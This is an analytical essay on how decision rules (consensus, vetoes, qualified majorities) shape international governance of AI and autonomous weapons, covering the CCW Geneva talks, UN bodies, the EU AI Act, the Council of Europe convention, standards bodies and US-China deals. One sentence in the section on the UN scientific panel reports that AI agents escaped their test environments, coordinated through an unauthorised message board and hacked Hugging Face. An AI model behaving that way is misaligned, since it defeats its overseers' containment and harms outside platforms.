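Since 2014, governments have met in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons to discuss limits on weapons that select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. They decide by consensus. Not all of these weapons use AI, but AI that picks targets can make a weapon harder to predict. The leading military powers take part, and several do not want new law. The talks are therefore a long test of how consensus works on a question about AI.

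### A treaty that grows by protocols

States adopted the convention in 1980 to prohibit or restrict conventional weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026). Its limits are in protocols on subjects such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, and each state chooses which protocols to join. Cuba, for example, has kept to the original protocol on mines and declined the 1996 amended version.

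The founding conference adopted the treaty by consensus, and Article 8 requires states to adopt new protocols the same way. The parties have since extended the practice to almost all their work, including that of their experts. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention could vote when consensus failed over Syria, but under this treaty a single objection can hold up even a procedural decision.

Consensus also covers the rules of procedure, which the parties confirm before a meeting starts work. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, Russia accepted the rules only on the understanding that non-governmental observers would keep to their specialist subjects and not accuse any state. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript, the Russian delegate added that the confirmation would otherwise be "null and void". Since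 one state's objection can block confirmation of the existing rules, a majority cannot replace them with rules that set a lower decision threshold.

### From "possible measures" to an instrument

In 2013 the parties asked for an informal meeting of experts on autonomous weapons. They held three, in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, and then set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts open to every party. By 2019 they had agreed on principles, including that international law applies to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for their use.

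Agreement on new law was harder. The Sixth Review Conference, in December 2021, produced no mandate to negotiate a treaty because Russia, the United States and others opposed one, as News' *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots* (2021) reported. The parties gave the experts more work instead, and in November 2022 they extended it for another year. The wording of the mandates of 2021, 2023 and 2026 shows how far the talks have moved:

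| Decision | Task for the experts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" | A 2022 report with no prohibitions or regulations |
| November 2023 | "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" | Elements adopted in September 2026 |
| November 2026 | Elaborate an instrument by consensus in 2027 and 2028 | Due in 2028 |

The 2023 mandate also required the experts not to prejudge the nature of the instrument, so its elements could lead to a treaty or to voluntary guidelines.

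Russia used its consent to the meetings as leverage. In 2023 it objected to the participation of observers, so the parties held their whole annual meeting informally and negotiated its outcome behind closed doors, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting of high contracting parties concludes with lowest common denominator outcomes*. The 2024 meeting was informal for the same reason. In 2025 the parties avoided the dispute by cutting the meeting to 31 minutes and skipping the general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*.

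The experts still finished their task in the early hours of 5 September 2026. India welcomed the first agreed working description of a lethal autonomous weapons system and the text's two-tier approach, which would prohibit some of these weapons and regulate the rest. But Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) called the final report significantly watered down. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours editing the draft and removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike. Brazil complained of "important shortcomings" but considered the report a solid basis for negotiations.

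### The Seventh Review Conference

The parties review the convention about every five years. Before the November 2026 review conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control, according to *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (Associated Press, in the Los Angeles Times, 2026). They wanted a binding treaty within a year.

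Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted more than 95 countries that spoke in favour of a treaty during the week. Reuters put the number at about 100. If 95 of the 128 parties had voted for the proposal, it would have had the support of 74% of the membership, enough to pass under a two-thirds rule, but the counts may include some states that are not parties.

The conference opened on Monday 16 November and stalled before noon. Russia blocked the agenda by objecting to letting observers, including the European Union and civil society organisations, take part in the debate, according to *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*, an AFP report in The Straits Times. The president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, suspended the proceedings for informal consultations instead of calling a vote. Six hours later he was still looking for a solution.

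Much of the week's work then took place behind closed doors. On the last day, the Egyptian delegation shouted at the president because several states outside the convention could not attend the negotiations, according to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, which relays the Guardian's account.

The parties reached a deal at about 4:30 on Saturday morning. The text uses the word "elaboration" because some delegations had rejected "negotiation", according to Digi24's *ONU a convenit să elaboreze reguli pentru armele autonome letale*, which cites AFP. The table compares the deal with what the two sides had asked for.

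| | The seven states | United States | Adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time allowed | One year | Five years | Two years |
| Task | Negotiate | Develop an instrument | "Elaborate" an instrument |
| Legal form | Binding | Non-binding | Left open |

The two sides compromised on the timetable and postponed the dispute over legal form. Thöni said afterwards that the parties would decide at the end whether the text should be binding, non-binding or a mixture, according to Yeni Şafak's *Cenevre'de ölümcül otonom silahlar için mutabakat sağlandı*. The experts will make a recommendation on this in 2028.

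Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement". Beatrice Fihn of the advocacy group Lex International said it put off the problem for two more years. The mandate goes beyond a list of elements, because the experts now have to write the instrument. But every sentence of the instrument will need consensus, and so will its legal form.

The procedural dispute over observers also kept the parties from formally reviewing the convention and its protocols, which is the purpose of the conference. This held up work unrelated to autonomous weapons. In September, Ireland had raised the reported use of incendiary weapons in Ukraine, Gaza, Lebanon and Syria, and several states wanted regular discussion of the protocol that restricts these weapons.

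### Which states resisted

Reports agree that Russia, the United States and Israel opposed binding rules, but they differ on other states. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante* (2026), from the Spanish agency EFE, names only those three as the main source of the blockage. The Guardian also lists South Korea, Japan, Turkey, Britain, France and Germany as preferring a non-binding agreement. That list is hard to reconcile with its description of European and NATO states as supporting a new protocol or being open to one.

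Governments' statements and votes are better evidence. The next table draws on the September transcript, earlier joint statements and a vote in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee in October 2026.

| State | Its own statements and votes |
|---|---|
| Russia | Full compliance with existing law is the answer; decisions by consensus; voted no in October |
| United States | A new mandate that builds on the experts' report; a five-year process towards a non-binding instrument; voted no |
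| Israel | Ready to continue discussions; the report does not prejudge the form of any result; voted no |
| China | In favour of new rules for emerging technologies; a work plan acceptable to all; abstained |
| France | A new mandate to discuss a future instrument |
| Germany | Wants to move on from the report by finding consensus |
| Japan | Universal rules that can command consensus, within the convention |
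| South Korea | Talks should stay within the convention |

France and Germany were also among the 39 parties that were ready to move to negotiations on the basis of the experts' draft, according to the *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS*, which Brazil delivered on their behalf. Supporting negotiations does not commit a government to a binding result, which may explain why reporters placed the two countries on different sides. During the conference France sought support for a mix of binding and non-binding provisions, according to the news aggregator Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*.

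China's position is the hardest to classify. It spoke in favour of new rules in September and abstained in October, and Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations described its position as a "carefully cultivated ambiguity". In a consensus body, China can maintain this ambiguity with few consequences as long as another state objects first.

Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia delayed the talks deliberately, while the Americans looked for a text that everyone could accept. But the United States had voted against the October resolution and wanted a non-binding result. Even if Russia had dropped all its objections, the United States would probably still have objected to the seven-state proposal.

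### Why the opponents agreed to anything

Under consensus, Russia or the United States could have blocked any new mandate. The experts' mandate ended in 2026, so without a decision the talks under the convention would have lapsed. Supporters of a treaty could then have argued that the forum had failed and taken the subject to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. That possibility helps to explain why neither country blocked a new mandate.

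The states that resist a treaty have reason to keep the talks within the convention. In September the United States called it "the best and most credible forum" for the subject, and India warned against splitting the rules between different bodies. Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* alleges that the long mandate of 2023 was meant to keep work from developing in the Assembly. This is a campaign group's reading of others' motives, but it fits the model of outside options, in which a veto holder concedes just enough to keep the others from leaving.

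### Ways around the veto

Under Article 8 of the convention, a majority of the parties (currently 65) can call a conference to negotiate a new protocol, with all states invited. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 parties among the more than 70 states calling for negotiations. At the September meeting, Palestine asked for an Article 8 conference if the Review Conference failed to agree on a negotiating mandate. Such a conference would overcome a veto on starting negotiations, but one government could probably still block the result, because states adopt new protocols in the same way as they adopted the convention.

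The General Assembly can adopt resolutions without consensus. Its disarmament committee, on which every UN member sits, has approved a resolution on autonomous weapons each year since 2023. The votes in favour were 164 in 2023, 161 in 2024, 156 in 2025 and 163 in 2026. In 2026 only the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, and nine states abstained, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia.

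These votes show how many states object, which decisions by consensus do not. Yet four years of large majorities have not led to treaty negotiations. The UN General Assembly's 2025 resolution returned the subject to the parties to the weapons convention, where one state can block it, and called on them to complete the elements the experts have been drafting "with a view to future negotiations".

The Assembly could go further and open negotiations on autonomous weapons by vote, just as it adopted the Arms Trade Treaty by vote after three states had blocked consensus. Supporters have held back mainly because many of them want the military powers to take part. Even Brazil, which helped to lead the campaign for binding rules, told the September meeting that it strongly preferred adding a new protocol to the convention.

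The third route is to negotiate outside the UN, which states have done twice after being disappointed with results under the weapons convention. The convention's amended mines protocol of 1996 restricted anti-personnel mines but did not ban them. That October, Canada invited governments to return to Ottawa in December 1997 to sign a complete ban. Delegates agreed on the text in Oslo in three weeks, under rules that allowed a two-thirds vote, and 122 states signed it.

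Efforts to ban cluster munitions followed the same course. In October 2006, Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Sweden asked for a mandate to negotiate binding rules within the convention (United Nations, *Proposal for a mandate to negotiate a legally-binding instrument*, 2006). The Review Conference that year did not grant it. Norway started a separate process in February 2007, and 107 states adopted a ban in Dublin in May 2008. Four of those six governments were among the seven that asked for a mandate on autonomous weapons in 2026.

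Both treaties took about 15 months from the first invitation to a text or a signature. The talks on autonomous weapons have taken more than 12 years to reach a mandate to write an instrument whose legal status is undecided. The two bans are also much stricter than anything the weapons convention produced on the same subjects.

### A strict treaty without the main producers

The states with the most weapons, including the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan, have joined neither of the bans negotiated outside the consensus forum. Defenders of consensus take this as proof of their view. After the 2021 conference, diplomats said it would be of little use for dozens of countries to ban autonomous weapons they do not make. In September 2026, Japan argued that a forum with 128 parties, including the major powers, can produce rules that are both universal and effective.

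The usual reply is that willing states can go first and press the others to follow. According to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*, this largely worked with anti-personnel mines. Most of the 50 or so countries that once made them have stopped, and legal trade in them has almost ended.

Recent events have weakened that reply. Russia has used anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions in Ukraine, and the United States supplied Ukraine with cluster munitions in 2023. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice that they would leave the mine treaty because they feared a Russian attack. A ban can therefore lose members when a dangerous neighbour stays outside it.

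Suppose the states that would stay outside a strict treaty hold 80% of autonomous weapons, and the treaty stops 90% of harmful uses by its members. It would then stop 18% of harmful uses overall. A weaker rule that every state accepted and that stopped 30% of harmful uses would do better, but only if the parties adopted it. If the chance of adoption is below 60%, the strict treaty would stop more harmful uses on average. If stigma from the strict treaty also led outsiders to cut their harmful uses by a tenth, the treaty would stop 26% overall, and the weaker rule would need about an 87% chance of adoption to match it.

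The figures are invented, but they show that the case for consensus depends on it producing a rule. Consensus does not always prevent a ban. In 1995 the parties banned blinding laser weapons before any army had deployed them widely. But they have agreed to no new restrictions on any type of weapon since the amended mines protocol of 1996, although a 2003 protocol deals with clearing unexploded munitions.

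Autonomous weapons look harder to ban by consensus than blinding lasers were, because the major powers expect to rely on them. They also differ from mines in ways that would weaken a treaty joined only by willing states. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, points out in KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026) that individuals and armed groups can easily buy or build some of them. A software change may also be enough to let a drone operate without a human, so treaty members would find it hard to check one another's compliance.

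A protocol binds only the states that join it, which weakens the suggestion by defenders of consensus that the veto protects states from rules they reject. Russia could let the others adopt a protocol and stay out, as Cuba does with the amended mines protocol. The veto adds the power to stop other states from making a rule in this forum, with the authority of a UN convention behind it. Panama complained in September of consensus being used "as a power of a veto", and Human Rights Watch has accused some states of weaponising it.

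The better argument for consensus is that the United States and Russia have now accepted a shared description of these weapons and an outline of what to prohibit and what to regulate. A treaty negotiated elsewhere could borrow that language, and both would find it awkward to reject terms they had approved. But their edits also weakened the language, so a stricter treaty would have to restore what they removed, such as the human check on targets.

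The experts' new mandate runs out in 2028, and the parties will again need consensus to adopt a binding protocol, a voluntary text or another extension. Supporters of a treaty will be in a stronger position if enough governments are willing by then to negotiate elsewhere. Otherwise the opponents can offer another extension, as they did in 2021 and 2023.

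## Decision rules and votes in general AI governance bodies

Outside the weapons talks, governments can outvote one another on AI in several bodies. Except in the European Union, these votes have imposed no obligations on the governments that lost, which helps explain why they have tolerated the results.

| Body | Rule | Who can block | Main results on AI | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly | Majority of those voting, but usually no vote | Half of those voting | Scientific panel and Global Dialogue (2025), panel members (2026) | Inside the UN only |
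| UN Global Dialogue | No vote on the outcome | Nobody | Co-Chairs' summary (2026) | No |
| UN Security Council | 9 of 15, no permanent member against | One permanent member, or any 7 members | Debates and briefings | Its decisions can bind all UN members |
| EU Council, with the European Parliament | 15 of 27 states with 65% of the population | 13 states, or 4 with more than 35% of the population | AI Act (2024) | Yes |
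| Council of Europe AI convention | Every party must accept an amendment | One party | Treaty text (2024) | On states that ratify, once in force |
| ISO and IEC, the standards bodies | Two-thirds of participating members, and at most a quarter of all votes against | More than a third of participating members, or more than a quarter of all votes | Technical standards | Voluntary |
| United States and China | Both agree | Either | Dialogue and incident channel (2026) | Political commitment |

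### How the UN created its AI bodies

Each of the UN General Assembly's 193 members has one vote. Under Article 18 of the UN Charter, important questions, such as admitting a new member, need two-thirds of those voting, and other questions need a simple majority. Abstentions do not count as votes. The Assembly usually adopts texts without a vote, because sponsors revise them until nobody asks for one.

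Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations on the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of governments, companies and campaigners. By 17 July 2025, negotiators were on a fourth revised draft (United Nations, 2025). The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 26 August, according to the UN library's entry for *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (UN General Assembly, 2025).

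The UN General Assembly gave both bodies narrow tasks, limited to non-military AI. The panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. They review existing research and publish one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year. The Dialogue meets for at most two days a year. UN staff support both bodies within existing budgets, and any extra money must come from voluntary contributions.

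The phrase "non-prescriptive" was already in the July draft. Sponsors who need consensus have a reason to include such limits before anyone objects, but some supporters may also have wanted a purely scientific panel.

The United States let the AI resolution through that day without requesting a vote, though it could have forced one. At the same meeting, it requested a vote on a routine text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and lost 114 to 1 with 19 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

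The United States then hardened its public position. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN that the country would "totally reject" efforts by international bodies to control AI centrally, according to Axios (2025). In February 2026 the United States asked for the recorded vote on the panel's members.

### What the vote of February 2026 decided

Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against the 40 names, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. According to the United Nations, Ukraine supported the panel but objected to an expert nominated by Russia, whom the Ukrainian delegate linked to a state-owned bank. The other 72 members did not vote. The next table applies several decision thresholds to the same count.

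| Rule | Needed | Result with 117 for and 2 against |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of those voting | 60 of 119 | Passes |
| Two-thirds of those voting | 80 of 119 | Passes |
| Majority of all members | 97 of 193 | Passes |
| Two-thirds of all members, as for Security Council reform | 129 of 193 | Fails |
| Consensus | No objection | Fails |

The result under a rule requiring two-thirds of all members is less certain than it looks, because supporters would have worked harder to bring in absent members if they had needed 129 votes.

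A majority could pass this decision because an outvoted state's loss from complying, in Maggi and Morelli's terms, was close to zero. The Assembly can settle the UN's own appointments, so the 40 experts hold their posts whether or not the American government approves of them. But the Assembly's resolutions on governments' AI policies are only recommendations, and the vote doesn't require any American company to test or release a model differently.

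The opposition still created problems for the panel's supporters, including over funding. *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* (2025), from the Washington think tank AEI, argued before the vote that the UN's dependence on American funding put the new bodies' finances and independence in doubt. It also warned that any resolutions would be "effectively impotent" if the United States or China pulled back.

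The panel reviews published research, but American companies hold much of the unpublished evidence about the strongest models. The resolution gives the panel no power to demand this evidence, so a hostile host government also makes it harder to obtain.

The vote also broke with a practice of deciding by consensus that other members valued. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 developing countries and China, regretted that anyone had called a vote, as did Mexico. Days later, at an AI summit in New Delhi, Kratsios complained that forums such as the Global Dialogue kept up "a general atmosphere of fear", according to an AFP report carried by SpaceDaily.

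But the panel has worked without American approval. In September 2026 it published a brief on how AI agents built by OpenAI had escaped their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked the software platform Hugging Face. The Center on International Cooperation, a research centre, describes the brief in its review of that month's UN meetings, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). If appointing the panel's members had required consensus, the United States could have blocked the appointments, leaving no members to write such a brief.

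### A summary that nobody had to approve

Delegations from 163 countries attended the first full Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The meeting ended without a negotiated declaration. The Co-Chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, wrote an 18-page summary and released it on 8 September.

They identified four areas of "emerging convergence", which UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from the UN's digital technology office, lists:

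- AI holds promise for development if countries weigh its risks and build their own capacity.
- Unequal access to computing power, data and skills shapes which countries can develop and govern AI.
- Governments and companies should protect human rights, and children in particular, throughout an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

No state had to accept this text, so none could block it, but it is weaker evidence of agreement than a text adopted by consensus. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) finds no reference to human rights in the statements of the Group of 77 and China, Türkiye or Japan, whereas the EU, Australia and Uruguay referred to them explicitly. A government may leave out a subject without opposing it, but the Co-Chairs did not have to find out which governments would have objected to the sentence.

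The next Co-Chairs, the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, have a harder task. The resolution requires them to hold consultations among governments "to agree on common understandings" about priorities for AI governance, but it sets no decision threshold. If they follow the UN's usual practice, they will seek consensus, and one government could again weaken or stop the text.

According to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), the Dialogue's legitimacy comes from including every country, but this also makes it hard to get beyond the lowest common denominator. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, said that agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*). She urged governments to protect children from AI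 without waiting for a structure that all of them accept (Donmez, 2026, *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*).

The Assembly may decide whether to continue both bodies in the session that starts in September 2027, when it reviews the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement in which governments first promised to create them. The resolution sets no end date for the Dialogue, so the annual meetings would probably continue if the Assembly did nothing. The panel is more vulnerable to inaction because its members' terms end on 11 February 2029, and without new appointments it would have nobody to write its reports. A majority could make those appointments over an American objection, as it did in 2026.

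### The Security Council

All UN members have agreed to carry out the Security Council's decisions, which gives it a power the General Assembly lacks. On 23 September 2026, France held a ministerial briefing on the risks of the most advanced AI models during its month as the Council's president. It was the Council's first meeting specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control.

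Two permanent members have already resisted a larger role for the Council. Kratsios told the meeting that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Russia has long held that work in the Council would duplicate other forums, according to an earlier analysis by the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute. Either could veto a binding resolution. The Council can still hold a briefing over their objections, because the veto does not apply to procedural matters such as its agenda.

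### How three large states fell short in Brussels

The European Union's AI Act binds companies and governments, so losing a vote has much greater consequences for a member state in the EU Council than in the UN General Assembly. Member governments gave up unanimity for single-market laws of this kind in the 1980s.

In November 2023, late in the negotiations, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper on *foundation models*, the large models that developers can adapt to many uses. The European Parliament wanted binding duties for the companies that build them, while the three governments wanted codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany were prominent developers of such models.

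Germany had about 19% of the EU's population, France 15% and Italy 13%. Their combined 47% is well above the 35% that opponents need to block a decision, but three states are too few. The table uses population figures for 2023.

| States voting against | Number | Share of population | Do they block the law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany and France | 2 | 34% | No |
| Germany, France and Italy | 3 | 47% | No |
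| Germany, France, Italy and Malta | 4 | 47% | Yes |
| Spain, Poland, Romania and the Netherlands | 4 | 27% | No |
| The 13 smallest states | 13 | 10% | Yes |

If only the three had voted no, the other 24 governments could have adopted the Act with 53% of the population behind them.

The three were only one state short, however, and any fourth government, even the smallest, could have completed the block by voting against or abstaining. The Spanish government, which negotiated with the Parliament on the Council's behalf, therefore could not safely ignore them. The timing also favored the three because the Parliament faced elections in June 2024, and without a deal before then, foundation models would have stayed outside the law for longer.

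The Parliament, whose agreement the Act also needed, refused to rely on voluntary codes. Negotiators settled in December 2023 on light duties for all general-purpose models, such as technical documentation and a summary of the training data. Models that pose systemic risk carry heavier duties, including testing and the reporting of serious incidents. A code of practice became one way for companies to show that they comply. Chatham House, a London think tank, writes that France and Germany successfully lobbied to weaken the requirements. That is fair but incomplete, because France, Germany and Italy did not get the voluntary system they had proposed.

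On 2 February 2024 the ambassadors of all 27 governments endorsed the compromise. The endorsement alone does not show that there had been a dispute. Negotiators had changed the text until the reluctant governments could accept it, which answers König and Junge's puzzle about unused vetoes in this case.

### Changing the AI Act

Amending the AI Act takes a proposal from the European Commission, a qualified majority in the Council and the agreement of the Parliament. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's duties for *high-risk* systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026.

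The default favoured the stricter side in this case, because the duties would apply on the original date if the Council and the Parliament took no decision before August. A blocking minority that wanted the duties on time therefore only had to prevent agreement, whereas in 2023 delay had suited the governments that wanted fewer duties.

The Commission can change the Act's compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP by itself, and the change takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects within a few months. The Council therefore needs a qualified majority to block a change, rather than to approve one. That majority is 20 of the 27 governments, representing 65% of the population, instead of the usual 15 governments, because the Council is not voting on a Commission proposal. If France, Germany, Italy and 16 other governments opposed a lower threshold, they would still be one government short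 of blocking it. The Parliament can object by a majority of its members.

This is similar to the Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure, in which a limit can change without a new treaty. It goes further, because the Commission can act without the support of a majority of governments, as long as a majority does not oppose it. EU governments could accept such a rule partly because they can sue the Commission in the EU's courts if it exceeds its powers, a protection that members of a global body might not have.

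### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature on 5 September 2024. It is the first binding international treaty on AI in general. The ten signatories that day included the EU, the United Kingdom, the United States and Israel. China did not take part in drafting the treaty.

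The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. Because this threshold is low, no single state can keep the treaty from taking effect, but a state that does not ratify it has no duties under it. A year after the signing ceremony, the convention had not entered into force. For the United States to ratify it as a treaty, two-thirds of the senators voting would have to approve.

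The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers, made up of member governments, can adopt an amendment to the treaty, but the amendment takes effect only when every party has accepted it. Each new party therefore gains a veto. In the spatial model, this makes amendment harder only if the new party's position lies outside the range of the existing parties' positions. That would be more likely for a party from another region with a very different view of regulation than for another EU member.

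The text contains broad principles, such as transparency and oversight, so it will go out of date more slowly than a treaty that sets a compute threshold. A government that later wants precise limits on frontier models will find the unanimity rule a serious obstacle and may prefer a separate protocol for willing states.

The United States, an observer in the Council of Europe, influenced this treaty without having a vote. During the talks it pressed for rules that would cover the public sector but largely exempt private companies. The final text lets each party either apply the convention's duties to companies directly or address the risks from companies through other suitable measures. European governments wanted the United States to sign because it has the most AI developers, which gave it leverage much like Australia's in the bauxite association.

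### Two tests for a technical standard

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write AI standards through a joint committee. Their members are national standards bodies, some public and some private, and each country has one vote. In December 2023 they published ISO/IEC 42001, which describes how an organisation should manage its use of AI.

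A draft standard needs at least two-thirds of the votes from *participating members*, the countries that have undertaken to work on the subject, and no more than a quarter of all votes can be against it. Other countries can vote too, but their votes count only towards the second requirement.

| Participating members (for–against) | Other members (for–against) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 27–9 | None vote | Passes, with exactly 25% against |
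| 26–10 | None vote | Fails, with 28% against |
| 26–10 | 10–0 | Passes, with 22% against |
| 19–11 | 20–0 | Fails, with only 63% of participating members in favour |

When only participating members vote, the limit of one-quarter negative votes is stricter than the two-thirds requirement, so the real threshold is 75%. The two-thirds requirement matters when many other countries vote yes, because it prevents them from outvoting the participating members that did the work.

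Abstentions and negative votes without technical reasons are not counted. A government body that dislikes a standard must therefore give a technical reason, which the committee can answer, for its negative vote to count. This is a mild restraint, since an expert can usually find such a reason, but Geneva's consensus rule does not require any reason.

ISO and IEC use "consensus" more loosely than diplomats do, to mean general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. A single objector therefore need not stop the work, although somebody has to judge which interests are important.

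Standards are voluntary, which makes majority voting easier to accept, but they can acquire legal force later. WTO rules generally require governments to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, and European standards bodies can adopt an ISO/IEC text to help companies comply with the AI Act. A country that lost a vote on a technical standard could then find that standard in the rules of an export market.

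China has invested heavily in standards work. According to Stokel-Walker, the state-backed China Academy of Information and Communications Technology led an effort at the UN's AI for Good summit in July 2026 to turn a 2025 standard for testing foundation models into a shared evaluation system. The standard came from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency. Bilel Jamoussi, a senior ITU official, called standards the most practical entry point for cooperation on AI. Besides winning votes in such bodies, countries can gain the agenda setter's power that Tsebelis describes by sending experts to write the first draft.

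### What the United States and China have written down

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) names two obstacles to the UN's ambitions on AI: rivalry between the United States and China, and private companies' control over the technology. Both create de facto vetoes.

According to Chatham House, the United States is reluctant because it hosts many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them at home, so it gains little from an international limit. It says China could not accept inspections that gave outsiders access to confidential model weights and training methods. If that is right, a treaty without inspections might suit China but would not satisfy states that distrust China, and both governments would object to a treaty with inspections.

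The United States and China have reached only modest agreements on AI. An AI dialogue held in Geneva in May 2024 did not continue after the American administration changed, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. In Lima later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The next table lists the agreements of 2026.

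| Meeting | Agreement on AI | How it was put on record |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Hold talks between the two governments | Statement by China's foreign ministry |
| Washington, September | A dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for AI incidents | Matching texts from both governments |
| Shenzhen, November | Humans take part in major military decisions that use AI | Account by the US Treasury secretary |

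*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a news report, quotes both September texts, which are almost the same except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", the term President Trump prefers, and China calls it AI. Neither government explained what counts as an incident, how the channel will work or which agencies will use it, according to VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng*. Trump also ruled out sharing American advances in AI, saying the United States was far ahead.

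The November understanding is less well documented. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it in a television interview on 20 November. Unless the two governments also wrote it down, officials who later disagree about which operations count as "major" will have no shared text to consult.

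Both governments had reason to agree to exchange warnings, which requires little of them and could prevent a misunderstanding. Neither gave the other a say over its companies' training runs. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that at the Shenzhen summit Trump again opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. As long as the United States refuses first, China's willingness to accept binding limits remains untested, much as in the weapons talks.

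### Chips as a source of blocking power

A government that controls chips can stop some AI development without anyone's vote. On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its export rules to keep Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need licences, with an exemption for companies based in the United States. Those five countries had no vote on the rule, which restricts what their data centres can buy.

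Other governments share this power because the supply chain has chokepoints in several countries. U.S. companies such as Nvidia design the leading chips, TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan, and South Korean firms supply much of the specialized memory they need. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and the Dutch government has not let ASML ship its most advanced type to China.

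The number of governments needed to block a chip purchase depends on whether the buyer can replace the supplier. A country that needs American designs, Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines loses its supply if any one of the three refuses, so each effectively has a veto. If the country could buy equally good chips from two rival producers, both would have to refuse to cut it off. Chip controls therefore lose their force once an independent producer catches up. Bessent said in November that China's chip industry was probably many years behind, but that Chinese companies were ordering few of the Nvidia chips they could still buy because they were trying to build their own.

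Control over chip supply works better for stopping rivals than for making a rule that also binds the state that has that control. The United States can deny chips to a Chinese company without asking anyone, but no other state can easily use American-designed chips to enforce a limit that the United States rejects. Taiwan or the Netherlands could slow production, though this would seriously harm them and their alliances. An international limit on training would be more credible if the chip-producing states supplied only countries that follow it, but those states would first have to agree to do so.

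### Companies that decide on release

Companies decide what to release. According to Chatham House, they also hold most of the evidence a regulator would need, and regulators often rely on what the companies choose to share. Chatham House compares an industry estimate of $527 billion in capital spending by the largest cloud companies in 2026 with the €1 billion the EU allocated to implementing and enforcing its AI Act. The two sums pay for different things, but the gap helps explain why governments struggle to check a developer's claims about its model.

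A company can also refuse to serve a market. In 2024 Meta withheld new image-capable models from the EU, citing the unpredictability of European regulation. Such a threat is strongest against a small country with no developers of its own and weaker against a market the size of the EU, which has about 450 million people.

Reform can proceed without a company's consent more easily than without its home state's. A national parliament can require a licence before release, and a company in its territory must then obey, move or stop. No foreign government can impose the same requirement on a model that its developer keeps and uses at home. So far, neither the United States nor China has given an international body any authority over its developers.

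## Voting rules in draft designs for international AI bodies

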